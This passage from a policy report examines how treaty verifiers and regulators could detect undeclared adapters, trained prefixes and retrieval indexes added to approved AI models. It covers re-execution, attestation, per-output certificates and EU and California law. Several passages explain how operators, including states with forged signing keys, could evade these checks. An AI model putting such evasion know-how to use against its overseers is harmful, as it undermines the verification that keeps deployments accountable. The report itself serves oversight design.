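| Adapter | Usually | A separate file, then GPU memory | Re-execution with the declared configuration |
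| Trained prefix | Yes | A cache file, then the key-value cache | Re-execution from the declared text |
| New retrieval index | No | A disk or database outside the model | A record of the full prompts, compared with the approved documents |

A treaty rule against unauthorized training would nominally cover most adapters, because most are made by gradient training, which adjusts numbers step by step to improve a score. TinyLoRA was trained this way. But an operator can avoid the rule by computing an adapter directly, as Mazzawi and colleagues did with their patches. The treaty would therefore need to prohibit undeclared adapters however they are made.

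A snapshot of only the base weights misses an adapter, while a copy of all the chip's memory would include it. A workload certificate reveals the adapter only if the certified model includes adapters. Re-execution can detect the adapter either way, if it changes the sampled answers enough.

Gradient training produced the trained prefix but left every base weight frozen. A regulator who defines training as changing a model's weights might therefore conclude that no training occurred. The verifier can still start from an empty cache, run the declared text and compare the results. If the operator declares the trained cache, the results will match, and the verifier then has to determine whether the agreement permits the cache.

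Building the index does not train the approved model. The operator may run another model to turn documents into vectors, but that is inference. If the operator declares the full prompt, including the new passages, the approved weights will reproduce the answer, so re-execution misleadingly finds no problem. Someone still has to notice that the passages came from an unapproved index. Cankaya's network record could provide the evidence if the passages cross a monitored link, and so could a certificate that binds the full prompt to the output.

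### Operators with the resources of a state

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI while it is in use. One is a certificate for each output that identifies the input, the weights and the setup of the trusted execution environment. Ansari rates it "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years) because researchers have designed such certificates but no major provider offers one. Duddu and He's prototype, which also signs the system prompt, is an example of such a design.

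Ansari gives the more optimistic rating, two to three years, to attestation that a model runs in a trusted execution environment. He relied on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, none of which offered such attestation through their model APIs. Tinfoil already sells a service of this kind, so the rating describes the largest providers better than the technology.

Ansari also rated each method against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles. Against an operator with the resources of a state, none of the 20 methods was adequate. Ansari rated 17 inadequate, including the certificate for each output, and three partly effective:

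- attestation of the environment in which the model runs
- signatures on a model's tool calls and reasoning
- limits on how many requests a customer can make

A state can run the model on its own machines, where a provider's filters, records and account rules don't apply. It may also be able to steal signing keys, or force someone to hand them over, and then issue false certificates that look genuine. In the example, the state could load the adapter onto the approved model and sign a statement that no adapter was present. In Cankaya's design, rival parties run checks on separate computers to try to avoid depending on one such key.

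The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rechecked seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreed with five, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari rated the certificate for each output inadequate against a state because no provider offers it yet, so the rating does not show that a state could defeat a working version.

Ansari's results for fine-tuners are more directly relevant to adapters. A skilled fine-tuner can defeat filters and restrictions that depend on the model's own behavior by training that behavior away. Ansari argues that verification works better because an attestation would reflect the modified model. This is true only if the attestation covers everything the fine-tuner changed, including any adapter the server loads after launch.

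### When the law treats a model as changed

Existing law also has tests for when a changed model needs fresh scrutiny, and they are broader than a hash check. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

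Suppose the approved model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the criterion is 10²⁶. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, eight H100s perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in half an hour. An adapter or trained prefix made with that much computation would fall short of the criterion by a factor of about seven million. The new index uses no training computation and leaves the model unchanged, so it probably would not count as a modification.

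Because the criterion is only indicative, a regulator could argue that a small adapter had significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks. The regulator would need test results to support this, since the amount of computing used would suggest no significant change. The AI Act has a separate test for substantial modification of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. That test concerns a system's purpose and its compliance with safety requirements, so it could cover any of the three additions when the model is part of such a system.

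The guidelines treat the original developer differently. They count further development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duties continue, but retraining does not by itself create a new model in law, even if it changes every weight and therefore the hash.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new such model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified", but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report.

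For the approved model in the example, the answer would therefore depend on its developer's own rule. A rule based on training computation would exclude the adapter and the prefix, while one based on safety tests could include both. The index fits the law's wording least well, because giving a model new documents to read hardly makes it a new version. It is also unclear whether the law's duties would apply to a separate company that adds an adapter. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the frontier model, but its measure of a model's size includes both the original training and later fine-tuning.

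These tests can give a different result from a weight hash. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o would have changed the hash, but under the Commission's approach it was further development of the same model. The instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler that year required no training, so neither the Commission's computing criterion nor a weight hash would have detected them.
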